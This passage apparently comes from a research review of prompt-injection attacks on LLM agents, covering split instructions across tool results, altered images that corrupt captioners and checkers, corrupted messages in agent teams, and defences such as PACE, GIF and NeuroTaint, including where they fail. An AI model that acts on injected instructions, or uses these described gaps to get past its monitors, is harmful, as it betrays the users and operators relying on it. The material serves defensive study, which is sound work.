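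Splitting an instruction does not always help the attacker. On Ministral, a different automated attack that kept the instruction whole succeeded in 84.0% of cases, more than any version with the pieces in one text. In a controlled test on the four models where the split attack had gained most, splitting helped only when the pieces were surrounded by other text. The pieces never worked on their own but succeeded in 75.3% of cases inside 8,000 tokens of other text. The whole instruction succeeded in 29.3% of cases on its own and 25.3% inside the same amount of text. Lee and colleagues built on earlier evidence that models may carry out a harmful request they have pieced together from a long text even when they refuse the same request stated outright.

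### Did the attacks need both pieces?

To test whether one piece of a split attack could succeed without the other, Lee and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against four of the models, replaced one or both pieces with neutral text of the same length, and ran each altered version three times. The cue alone never worked. The cue with one piece worked in 0% to 29.3% of the previously successful cases, depending on the model and the setting. The second piece was usually more effective than the first. The 29.3% rate came from the second piece on Gemma in the email setting, where the cue and the first piece never worked.

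Most of these attacks therefore depended on combining the pieces. Some of the drop may be chance, since an unchanged attack that worked once can fail on a second run, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from every case to under a third. The successes with one piece also show that some "incomplete" pieces held enough of the instruction for the agent to guess the rest, so a filter that checked those pieces alone would have had something to detect.

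The removal tests used the version with both pieces in one retrieved text, so they do not directly show that the attacks across separate tool results needed both pieces. The separate-result version also differed in two other ways, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It repeated each piece three times, and it added a short passage to the first tool result encouraging the agent to remember and connect related information. Either change could have raised the success rate, so the gap between the one-text and separate-result columns does not isolate the effect of separation. The experiment does show that an agent can assemble an instruction from two tool results and act on it.

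Lee and colleagues leave several stronger defences for future work, so it is unclear how well the attack would survive them. One of these, MELON, checks whether the agent behaves the same way when the user's task is hidden from it. If it does, something other than the user may be directing it. Because MELON looks at behaviour rather than the wording of any one input, splitting an instruction might not help the attacker. The table's rates for split instructions on the seven agents may therefore overstate the danger to an agent with defences of this kind.

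### The number of inputs and the size of each change

The clearest comparison between limiting how many inputs an attacker can alter and limiting how much each one can change comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to earn a reward. In the multi-agent version, a team of these programs, called agents, might control the joints of a robot or several cars at a junction. The agents act on numerical sensor readings and contain no language model.

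Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let an attacker distort the readings of $m$ agents, each by at most $\varepsilon$. They measured harm as a safety cost, which rises when the team breaks its safety limits. They proved that an attack at a single step can raise the expected cost by no more than

$$2m^2\varepsilon L c\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

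Here $L$ is how sharply an agent's behaviour can change with its readings, $c$ limits one agent's influence on the cost, $p$ is the highest chance that any joint action leads straight to an unsafe state, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later costs count. The bound grows in proportion to the size of each change but with the square of the number of agents attacked. Suppose an attacker can distort one agent's readings by 0.06 or three agents' readings by 0.02 each. The total distortion is the same, but the bound is three times higher in the second case. For attacks that continue throughout a run, the bound has a further term that grows with $m^3\varepsilon^2$, so the size of each change matters more in those attacks.

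An upper bound shows only what an attacker cannot exceed. The measured costs grew much more slowly. The table gives results for one version of the attack on a team of six agents controlling simulated robotic hands, trained with four different algorithms:

| Training algorithm | No attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
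| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

Attacking three agents raised the cost 1.6 to 3.2 times as much as attacking one, so the effects were roughly additive or weaker. If the harm had grown with the square of the number of agents attacked, the ratio would have been nine. Costs also varied widely between runs. Attacking more agents kept raising the cost, but larger distortions did so only up to a point. With two or three agents under attack, the harm was greatest at a distortion of around 0.06, and going further did not reliably add to it.

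Zhu and colleagues also give an exact definition of doing more together than apart. They take the change in expected cost when all the compromised agents deviate at once and subtract the changes that each deviation would cause alone:

$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_i \Delta_i$$

A positive result means that the deviations reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they partly cancel out, as the uncoordinated changes to pictures and text did. The agents that the attacker leaves alone may compensate for unsafe behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks which anticipated this response did more harm.

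A budget that only counts compromised agents is incomplete because it leaves out which agents they are. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that finding the most damaging group of a given size is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known for solving every case. In 17 of 18 tasks, their approximate method found groups that were more damaging than those found by competing methods. Zhu and colleagues chose their compromised agents at random, so an attacker who can choose which agents to compromise might do more damage than their figures suggest.

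For an AI agent that reads web pages, a limit on the size of each change is also incomplete without a limit on how many inputs the attacker can reach, and which ones. The bound itself does not carry over, because it relies on readings with a natural scale and on controllers that respond smoothly to them. Text has no natural scale, and an agent does not respond to it smoothly. The team's members are also separate programs, each with its own readings, while a shopping agent feeds every channel into one model. Finally, Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker with access to the controllers' internals.

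### Why approving each input separately is not enough

If a rule judges each input without looking at the others, and it accepts description $a$ from one honest seller and manual $b$ from another, it must also accept a listing that contains both. When that combination is harmful, the rule can block it only by rejecting $a$ or $b$ everywhere, including in honest listings. Making the rule more accurate on single inputs doesn't solve this, because the harm depends on both inputs together.

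Neither input has to contain an instruction. One honest seller's description might promise a two-year warranty that the manual confirms. Another honest seller's manual might exclude drills bought online from the warranty, and the description clearly states this. The drill seller can pair the first description with the second manual. Each document is ordinary, but an agent that relies on the description will buy a drill that fails the user's conditions. The same problem arises with attacks on several components of one agent, and with add-ons that are harmful only in combination.

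Checking inputs separately can still stop some split attacks. A good filter might reject the cue in *Divide and Inject* because it instructs the agent in a place where the user expects only information. Filters might also catch the inputs that succeeded on their own in the experiments above. But approving each input separately does not show that the combination is safe, and a low attack success rate on each channel does not mean the rate will be low when an attacker uses all of them together.

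Chang and colleagues say that detecting split attacks may require a defence that links information across sources and tracks it across successive interactions. That takes a lot of computation for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls. Two hundred inputs form 19,900 pairs, and checking pairs could miss an attack split into three pieces. A checker could read everything at once instead, but if it is itself a language model, it would read all of the attacker's pieces together, just as the agent does.

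## How does an attacker's influence pass from one part of an agent to the next?

An operator might add a second model to check the agent's work, but that model may read the attacker's content too. Whether the check helps depends on how the content moves through the agent. Many agents have several parts, each working from what earlier parts produced. For example, one may describe images in words, another may choose the next action, and a third may judge the result. Wu and colleagues' Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE) framework, presented in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures influence at each handover between parts.

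### The agent as a graph

ARE represents an agent as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. One node stands for the environment, one for the end of the task, and the rest for the agent's components. An arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another if the second takes the first one's output as input. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested combine up to four kinds of component:

- A captioner turns each image into a sentence.
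- The policy model, a large language model, chooses the next action.
- An evaluator reads a finished attempt and accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the attempt, it writes a comment, called a reflection, and the policy model tries again.
- A value function scores several possible actions, and a search procedure uses the scores to pick one.

Suppose an edge carries some content $c$, such as a caption. Its adversarial influence, $\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)$, is the highest attack success rate that any later components could produce from it, provided the attacker does not also tamper with what those components read. Wu and colleagues assume that the same actions always have the same results, which makes the influence either 1 or 0. A caption scores 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal. An action scores 1 if it leads to that goal, and anything that comes straight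 from the untrusted part of a page scores 1 automatically. The weight of an edge $e$ is the expected value of this score:

$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\left[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\right]$$

Here $p_e$ is the distribution of content on the edge after the attack has passed through everything upstream.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which 80% of captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, and the policy model follows those instructions half of the time. The edge into the policy model has a weight of 0.8, and the edge out of it has a weight of 0.4. The incoming weight is 0.8 even though only 40% of the attacks can succeed, because a policy model that always followed the instructions would pursue the attacker's goal in all 80% of cases. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much of the attacker's influence this policy model removes. An edge that a run never uses counts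 as 0 for that run, so if an evaluator accepts 40% of first attempts, the edge into the second attempt can have a weight of at most 0.6.

A weight depends only on what comes before it in the agent, so a researcher who has measured a captioner once can reuse that measurement for every agent that starts with the same captioner and faces the same attack.

### Following an altered image

Wu and colleagues adapted VisualWebArena, a collection of test websites, to create 200 attack tasks called VWA-Adv. They chose user tasks that an agent could already complete without an attack, and started each run on the page that held the attacker's content. The rates therefore describe an agent that is certain to encounter the attack. In some tasks the attacker tries to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its price or colour, and in others to make it take an unwanted action, such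 as putting the item in the cart.

Most of the component tests used GPT-4o as the policy model and an attack that slightly altered one picture. An attacker who knew the captioner's internals got their text into 92% of the captions, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of the tasks. GPT-4o thus removed about two-thirds of the influence that reached it. The older GPT-4V removed much less, so the attack succeeded in 67% of tasks.

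When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, an attacker with no access to its internals corrupted 38% of them and succeeded in 19% of tasks. Without captions, the policy model saw the picture only as a small part of a screenshot, and the success rate fell to 10%. Text placed directly in the listing succeeded in 40% of tasks. A captioner that helps an agent understand images can therefore also make a slightly altered image nearly as dangerous as text.

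### When a checker reads the attacker's content

Wu and colleagues then added a checking component to the agent with a 31% attack success rate. In one version this was an evaluator, with at most two attempts per task. In the other it was a value function that chose among three possible actions. For each component, they supplied either an honest caption or one from the attacked captioner:

| Agent | Altered caption to policy model only | To both | To checker only |
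|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 31% | – | – |
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function (tree search) | 26% | 38% | 8% |

The policy model produced attempts that served the attacker in 31% of tasks. With an unaltered caption, the evaluator accepted such attempts in 18% of tasks, and second attempts added 7%, for a total of 25%. With the altered caption, the evaluator accepted them in 21% of tasks, so second attempts must have accounted for about 15%. Only 6% of runs produced a reflection that promoted the attacker's goal, so most of the second attempts that served the attacker had another cause, probably that the policy model read the same altered caption again when it retried.

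The value function similarly tended to give the attacker's preferred action a low score when the caption was honest and a high score when it was altered. Even when the policy model saw only honest captions, the search proposed some actions that the policy model would rarely have taken, and the value function, misled by altered captions, sometimes picked one that served the attacker.

In every column, the attacker could alter one picture by the same maximum amount per pixel. Only the set of components that read the picture's caption differed, yet the attacker's success rate ranged from 8% to 38%. An influence budget that counts altered inputs would not distinguish these cases. Neighbouring rates differ only slightly, since a rise from 31% to 36% is about ten tasks in 200, but both kinds of checker changed the rate in the same direction.

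In the graph, a checker that reads only trusted content typically blocks some influence. A checker that reads the attacker's content adds a new edge of weight 1 and may let in more influence than it blocks. For the drill purchase, a checker could compare the order with the user's $120 limit without reading the listing. To confirm the two-year warranty, it would have to read the description or the manual, both of which the seller wrote.

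Some designs give the checker a different source or a different model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes checkers that compare a screenshot with the page's underlying code, or ask a second, independent model. It presents them as a best-effort defence with no formal guarantee. A second source helps only if the attacker can't make it agree with the first, and the drill seller controls both the photo and the text around it. A checker that runs on the same model as the planner may help even less. Wang (2026), in *PlanFlip*, reports cases in which such a checker approved plans that an injection had changed.

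Chu takes Wu and colleagues' results as evidence against the assumption that more reasoning steps make agents safer, at least in the configurations tested. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini often became harder to attack when given more computing time to reason, though not on every kind of attack. The two findings are compatible because longer reasoning inside one model does not add a component that reads the attacker's content, as adding an evaluator or a value function may.

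The percentages in the table come from old models. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the others in the study are of the same generation or older. Later researchers have reused the tasks and reported final outcomes on them. *ShieldAgent* (2025) used them to test guardrails, and *AgentVigil* (2025) ran the original attacks on several later models and found that they worked best on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tried the attack on SeeAct, a web agent with a different design, where it rarely succeeded. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the effect of letting a checker read the attacker's content does not depend on any one model.

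### A bound without a new experiment

Wu and colleagues also used the weights to assess a defence. Telling the policy model to ignore injected instructions did not help, and rewording untrusted text lowered the attack success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. A consistency check worked much better. GPT-4o described each image separately, and its description replaced any caption that disagreed with it. This cut the attack on the captioner to nearly zero but required many more model calls, because most of the pages held more than ten images.

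But the check also reads the altered image. Wu and colleagues already knew that an attacker could corrupt 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so they reused that figure as the upper limit on the share of attacks that could get past the check. Its match with the tree-search rate is a coincidence. The real rate might well be lower, since the agent that relied on GPT-4o's captions had followed only half of the corrupted ones.

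The 38% is an upper bound only for one attack and only for influence that passes through captions. It covers everything the policy model might do with the captions, but a stronger attack could corrupt more of them, and Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as giving a lower bound on the risk. If the policy model also sees the altered picture in a screenshot, the picture can affect it directly, and that route alone produced the 10% rate.

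### Edge weights as a budget

Edge weights can't serve as a budget for the whole agent, because they can't predict the effect of a joint attack from measurements of the parts. Each weight holds only if the attacker reaches nothing further downstream. Of the 31 percentage points that reached it, the evaluator let through 18 (58%) with an unaltered caption and 21 (68%) with an altered one. The share that a component lets through depends on what else it reads, so Wu and colleagues had to measure each joint attack separately.

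That share also varies with the attack. GPT-4o acted on about a third of the corrupted captions when the attacker targeted the separate captioner, and on half when GPT-4o wrote the captions itself.

In the table, the rate from misleading both components is roughly the sum of the rates from misleading each one alone. For the agent with an evaluator, misleading only the policy model gave 25% and misleading only the evaluator gave 8%, a sum of 33%, while misleading both gave 36%. For tree search, the sum is 34% and the joint rate was 38%. The joint rates exceed the sums by only three or four points, or six to eight tasks, which is too few to establish that the two effects reinforce each other.

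Longer chains of components raise the same problem. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks that spread through a series of computer tasks, assumes that a constant share $\gamma$ of attacks survives each step. If $\eta$ is the success rate on the first task, the rate on task $N$ is approximately

$$\eta\,\gamma^{N-1}$$

With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the rates for the first four tasks would be 80%, 40%, 20% and 10%. *SynChain* reports that success did collapse in chains of more than three tasks.

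Influence does not always fade like this. *FORGE* (2026) studied agents that research a question by splitting it into smaller ones and searching for answers. After an attacker planted a single document, 23.7% of the retrieved documents contained planted content, and 21.7% of the agent's new questions and 19.5% of its recorded findings followed the attacker's claims. Very little of the influence seems to have disappeared between these steps, although the percentages are shares of different things, so their ratios don't measure how much of it survived.

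An attacker's influence can also become more likely to survive with each step. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) studied agents that use feedback to revise a plan over several rounds. The agents corrected a planted bias 46% of the time at first, but the rate fell to 13% and then 7% for biases that survived. If these are the rates for three successive rounds, about 44% of biases would survive all three, compared with 16% if the correction rate had stayed at 46%. Extrapolating from the first round alone would therefore greatly underestimate how much influence reaches the final decision.

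A chain may also branch. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested attacks that copy themselves from agent to agent. Some models passed the attack on more often than they carried out its harmful action, so the action's success rate does not limit how far the attack can spread.

### Messages between several agents

An edge weight describes how much influence reaches a point, and the worst case is assumed for what happens next. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much harm follows once the content at a point is false. They studied teams of language-model agents that send each other messages. In the main scenario, five agents handle refunds and warranty claims, with separate roles for talking to the customer, looking up records, checking policy, carrying out transactions and supervising.

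In each test, they replaced the messages on one edge with plausible but false information and let the other agents run normally. They counted how often the team failed a task it had previously got right. The most damaging 20% of edges accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. The attacks' average success rate was about 35% when the agents formed a single chain, but about 10% when every agent could message every other, which let them compare information from several sources.

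In the tests by Li, Domico and colleagues, a budget that added up the attack success rates for single edges would overstate the danger of corrupting several together. They ranked the edges by importance, using the shape of the network and the effect of removing or blanking messages in honest runs. The attack success rate was 48% when the top two edges were corrupted together, 46% with the top three, and 47% with the top five. Once the most important messages are false, corrupting more seems to change few further decisions. In the agents with checkers, by contrast, the sum was slightly too low.

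An attacker also has to reach an edge to use it. Altered messages from internal agents, such as the supervisor, did the most damage, with attacks succeeding around 70% of the time in a ring-shaped team, but an outsider usually can't alter these messages. Attacks succeeded 5% to 18% of the time on edges that carried customers' messages or reports on records that users can edit. The database reports were more dangerous because the other agents treated the reports as facts more readily than what customers wrote. The drill seller's one number in the price-lookup result may likewise have more effect than its length suggests.

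The ranking can guide defenders, but attackers can use it too. In a test on three sparsely connected layouts, the defender guarded the two top-ranked edges and the attacker corrupted three edges. The attacker succeeded in 9.2% of cases when it knew the ranking but not which edges were guarded, and in 58.3% when it also knew which were guarded and chose others. To stop an attacker who can choose a route, a defence has to block every path to the harmful action.

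### Blocking every path with a cut

A cut is a set of edges that interrupts every path between two points in a graph. Finding one requires knowing which paths exist, but not how much influence each carries. *AgentFlow* (2026), for example, builds a graph from an agent's program code and checks whether data that a prompt controls could reach the inputs of a sensitive tool, without assigning a weight to that influence.

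Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, compute a cut while the agent is running. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, PACE works through these steps:

1. It records where each argument of the call came from and links it to the data the agent has already handled.
2. It marks as sources all data of untrusted origin, everything derived from that data, and any secrets such as passwords.
3. If fixed rules class the call's effect as unsafe, it marks that effect as the target.
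4. It gives each edge of the proposed call a capacity, which is the declared cost of blocking that edge. Edges that record past events have infinite capacity, since nobody can undo them.
5. It finds the cheapest cut that separates the sources from the target.

By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the lowest total cost of a cut equals the largest flow the graph can carry from the sources to the target. PACE therefore calculates a flow, but one measured in the cost of intervening, not the amount of influence. An edge that carries one digit from a web page may have the same capacity as one that carries a page of instructions.

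The calculation also turns out to be simple. Let $e_T$ be the edge from the call to its effect, and let $A^*$ be the set of arguments that a source can reach. If $A^*$ is not empty, the cost of the cheapest cut is

$$\min\{\kappa(e_T),\ \kappa(A^*)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is the total cost of blocking the edges concerned. PACE either blocks the whole call or neutralises every argument that a source can reach. Suppose the drill order contains a product number and a price from outside pages, and a delivery address from the user. If neutralising the first two would cost 2 and 3 and blocking the order would cost 4, PACE blocks the order.

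In practice, PACE rarely has the option of neutralising an argument. It may do so only if the operator can vouch that the agent would have made the call whatever that argument contained, and operators seldom can when a language model chooses the calls. On one benchmark, PACE proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls but never carried one out by rewriting an argument.

Blocking every call with a path from untrusted data would also stop many legitimate ones, including the purchase that the user asked for. PACE therefore has a second check, which compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately with the model Qwen-3.8-27B. On the AgentDojo cases the results were:

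| Version | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Cuts only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Full PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% |

The cuts alone stopped every attack but also most of the user's tasks. The authority check was as secure on these cases and far less disruptive, and across the benchmarks Li, Wang and colleagues credit it with most of the gain in security. If the authority check approves a call that the cut would block, full PACE can restore it, which reopens the path the cut had closed. All the experiments used this version, but the formal guarantee of separation applies to a stricter one that never restores such calls.

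Even the stricter guarantee covers only paths that appear in the graph. If the model reads a page and then writes an argument in its own words, PACE may find no link between the two. The drill seller could exploit this gap with a description that persuades the model to choose the wrong drill, without any of the description's text appearing in the order. The authority check may not help either, because it can establish that the user authorised the purchase of a drill, but the order contains no evidence of whether that drill has a two-year warranty.

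## Can an attacker's influence be measured in bits?

PACE can lose track of a page's influence once the model paraphrases what it has read. Another approach is to measure how much the output depends on the input, regardless of wording. Researchers have studied this for ordinary programs for decades, under the name quantitative information flow, and in 2026 they extended it to language models.

### From leaked secrets to attacker influence

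The field began by studying how secrets leak. A password check must reveal something about the password, since even a rejection rules out one guess. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) uses this example to show that small leaks matter, because someone with enough attempts learns the whole password even though each attempt reveals little. A random four-digit PIN holds 13.3 bits of information, and the first attempt reveals about 0.0015 bits on average.

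A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For an input $U$ and an output $Y$, it is

$$I(U;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output and $H(Y \mid U)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the input. Suppose the drill seller tosses a coin to choose between two descriptions. If the agent always buys after reading the first and never after reading the second, the mutual information between description and purchase is 1 bit. If it buys 75% of the time after the first and 25% after the second, knowing the description still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

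*Quantification of Integrity* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) applied the same measure to attackers by replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". The resulting measure, called contamination, is the information that someone who sees a program's trusted inputs and outputs can learn about its untrusted inputs. One example program outputs whether a trusted bit and an untrusted bit differ. Anyone who knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted bit from the output, so the contamination is 1 bit.

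Adding up the bits measured for each run or input can give the wrong total. In another of their examples, the user runs a program twice on the same untrusted input, learning its last bit and then its last two bits. Measured separately, the runs contribute 1 and 2 bits, which sum to 3, but the user has learned only 2. For separate inputs, the sum can also be too low. If two attackers each supply a random bit and the program outputs whether the bits differ, the output reveals nothing about either bit alone but reveals 1 bit of information about the pair.

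Mutual information is also an average over the possible inputs, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose only one description in a thousand would persuade the agent to buy. If the seller picks at random, the mutual information is 0.011 bits, but a seller who has found the right description controls the decision. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a 2009 measure by Newsome, McCamant and Song that takes the logarithm of the number of outputs the attacker can produce. It gives 1 bit here, however rare the successful description is.

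Averages cause a related problem for secrets. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) builds on the work of Smith, who noticed that two programs can leak the same number of bits but give an attacker very different chances of guessing the secret in one try.

None of these measures shows how harmful the attacker's influence is. A single bit can decide whether the agent places the order, while a harmless summary of the listing may carry hundreds of bits.

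### Geometric Information Flow

In a language model, any token of the input may slightly affect any later token, so all-or-nothing labels tend to spread to almost everything the model writes. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, propose measuring the strength of the effect instead. Their method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), works as follows:

1. Choose a stretch of the prompt, $T$, and a position in the output, such as a price in a tool call. The model represents each token in $T$ as a list of numbers called an embedding.
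2. Add a small random perturbation $U$ to those numbers. Each part of $U$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau$. The rest of the prompt stays fixed.
3. Observe how the probabilities of the possible next tokens change. The aim is to find the mutual information between $U$ and the token $Y$ that the model picks.
4. Calculating this exactly would mean averaging a very complicated function over every possible perturbation. GIF therefore replaces the model, near this one prompt, with a Gaussian channel, which multiplies $U$ by a fixed matrix and adds random noise. The matrix makes each small perturbation about as detectable in the channel's output as in the model's.
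5. Read off the mutual information of the channel, which has an exact formula.

The formula is

$$\mathrm{GIF}_T(\tau; x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M), \qquad M = J^\top W^\top F W J$$

$x$ is the prompt, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\det$ is the determinant and $\top$ marks a transpose. $J$ describes how the model's internal state at the chosen position changes with each number in the embeddings of $T$. $W$ turns that state into a score for every possible next token. $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities, describes how sensitive those probabilities are to the scores. $M$ combines $J$, $W$ and $F$, so it measures how visibly the output shifts when the embeddings of $T$ move in a given direction.

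The score is a sum over independent directions. Direction $i$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \tau\lambda_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the effect in that direction (an eigenvalue of $M$). For example, if the logarithm is base 2 and $\tau\lambda_i$ is 15, 3 and 0 in three directions, the contributions are 2, 1 and 0 bits, for a total of 3 bits.

Štorek and colleagues illustrate the score with an agent that screens job applicants. Its system prompt requires at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript hides an instruction in their CV to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to the injected text, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to everything else. The recommendation was therefore much more sensitive to the injection than to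 the hiring criteria. The 82 bits measure how visible small changes to the injected text would be in the recommendation, not how many different recommendations the applicant could have obtained by writing something else.

### What the guarantee covers

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF is locally sound:

$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF}_T(\tau;x) + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0$$

The term $o(\tau)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\tau$ as $\tau$ shrinks, so for sufficiently small perturbations the score does not significantly understate the true flow. The proof assumes that the model's internal state responds almost linearly near the original prompt. Within some radius of that prompt, the error of the linear approximation must be at most a constant times the square of the perturbation's size.

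The true mutual information measures how far, on average, each perturbed set of next-token probabilities is from the average of all the perturbed sets. The proof first replaces that average set with the original, unperturbed probabilities, which can only raise the result. For small perturbations, the average difference is then approximately $\tfrac{\tau}{2}$ times the sum of the $\lambda_i$. The GIF score differs from this value only by an amount of order $\tau^2$, which is included in the error term.

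A computer has verified each step of the proof in the language Lean. The check covers the mathematics under the stated assumption, not whether a particular deployed model satisfies it. It also takes the estimation method's published accuracy guarantee as given. Calculating $M$ exactly would take thousands of passes through a large model for each output token, so the working system estimates the sum of the $\lambda_i$ from a small number of random probes.

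The guarantee applies to small random changes to an embedding, but a seller attacks by replacing words, and changing "two-year" to "no" is not that kind of change. The theorem also gives no numerical limit on the error for a change of a given size, whereas a certificate for an image classifier covers every change up to a stated size. Even a score of zero means only that small changes have no first-order effect.

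The guarantee also assumes that the rest of the prompt stays fixed. The formal definition of $T$ would allow a scattered set of tokens, but Štorek and colleagues present $T$ as one contiguous stretch. They give no result that relates the scores of several stretches to the effect of changing them all at once. Low scores for the drill's description and for its manual therefore do not bound the seller's total influence.

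### Finding attacks by their influence

Štorek and colleagues decide whether an action is suspicious by ranking the input tokens by score. They ignore the sizes of the scores, which are not calibrated across the methods they compare. The sizes are also harder to estimate than the order. In a check on 150 output tokens with a small model, the estimates differed from the exact values by about 36% at the most accurate setting, but the rank correlation was 0.988. A rule that blocks any action with more than, say, ten bits of untrusted influence would need more reliable numbers.

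The main evaluation tested six open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB test prompt injection, and MSB focuses on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. AgentDAM tests whether browser agents leak private information. For each action, Štorek and colleagues measured what share of the most influential tokens belonged to the injected text or private data. They then tested how well this share separated runs with a violation from runs without one.

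The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen violating run gets a higher share than a randomly chosen harmless one, averaged over the six models and using the 30 most influential tokens. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | Attention weights | Simple gradient | GIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| MSB | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AgentDAM | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Attention weights, which some earlier defences use, measure how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. They did worse than GIF on average, but better for Gemma-4-31B on AgentDojo (0.81 against 0.75). The simple gradient method, which measures only the effect on the score of the token the model chose, almost matched GIF. Most of the gain over attention therefore seems to come from using gradients at all. The fuller geometry behind the theorem improved detection slightly when the ranking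 was cut off at five tokens, and hardly at all at 30.

Štorek and colleagues describe GIF's recall, the share of violations it catches, as near-perfect, but their main tables report how well it separates violations from harmless runs, which is far from perfect on AgentDAM. The test also relies on the benchmarks' labels for the injected text, which a real defence would not have. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, asked to pick out the influential tokens in a sample of runs, averaged 0.78 on the same measure of separation, compared with 0.87 for GIF. Using GPT-5.5 cost about $148 per model tested, compared with $16 for GIF.

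Untrusted text often has a strong influence for legitimate reasons. The drill's listed price should affect the order, so ranking text by influence does not distinguish an attack from ordinary use. In a second test, GIF passed the one to three most influential stretches to a language model, which allowed or blocked the action. This worked 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as having the same model read the whole record. Passing a single stretch used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB. With three stretches, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on those two benchmarks at less than one-eightieth of the cost. But the model that allows or blocks the action still reads the attacker's words, as did the checkers that were misled in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. The test also used the benchmarks' own attacks, which were not designed to evade GIF.

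GIF needs access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give for their best models. Štorek and colleagues therefore used Qwen 3 0.6B to score AgentDojo runs by two larger models, one of them 200 times its size. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. The small model apparently finds much of the same influential text, but the theorem then applies to the small model and gives no guarantee about the larger ones.

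Measuring influence can also reveal attacks that outcome checks miss. In one AgentDojo run, an injection told the agent to send the contents of an email to the attacker. The agent used the attacker's address but sent the wrong text, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31% of the flow into the address to the injection.

### Tracing influence through paraphrase, decisions and memory

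GIF scores text that the model has in front of it. If the shopping agent saves a note about the drill seller and uses it a week later, GIF might identify the note as influential, but it would not trace the note back to the listing. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present a tool called NeuroTaint that follows such chains. It examines the record of a finished run, looking for three kinds of influence:

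- **Content that survives rewriting.** The agent's report repeats the seller's warranty claim in different words.
- **Influence on a decision.** The description persuades the agent to buy, but none of its text appears in the order.
- **Delayed influence through memory.** A note based on the listing affects a later purchase.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of where content came from and stores origin labels with anything the agent saves to memory. When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint compares the action's contents with each untrusted source that could have reached it, first by exact wording and then by meaning. If it finds no match, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral. The model also gives a confidence score, but Cai and colleagues caution that this score is self-reported and not a calibrated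 probability. NeuroTaint therefore identifies sources of influence but doesn't measure their influence in bits.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, a system that enforces trust labels, found 108. It also raised 106 false alarms, largely because it treats any path from source to action as evidence of influence. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses, and found about two-thirds of the flows on the other 16.

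Heavy rewriting was the hardest case for NeuroTaint. Ten of its 13 misses were flows that it had to recognise by meaning, including two that passed through memory or another agent. It found 37 of the 40 flows that required the question about a neutral source. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1-mini, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. The stronger model seems to have resisted many of the attacks before they reached an action. TaintBench labels each scenario by the flow it was designed to produce, so these resisted attacks count as misses even if they had no influence.

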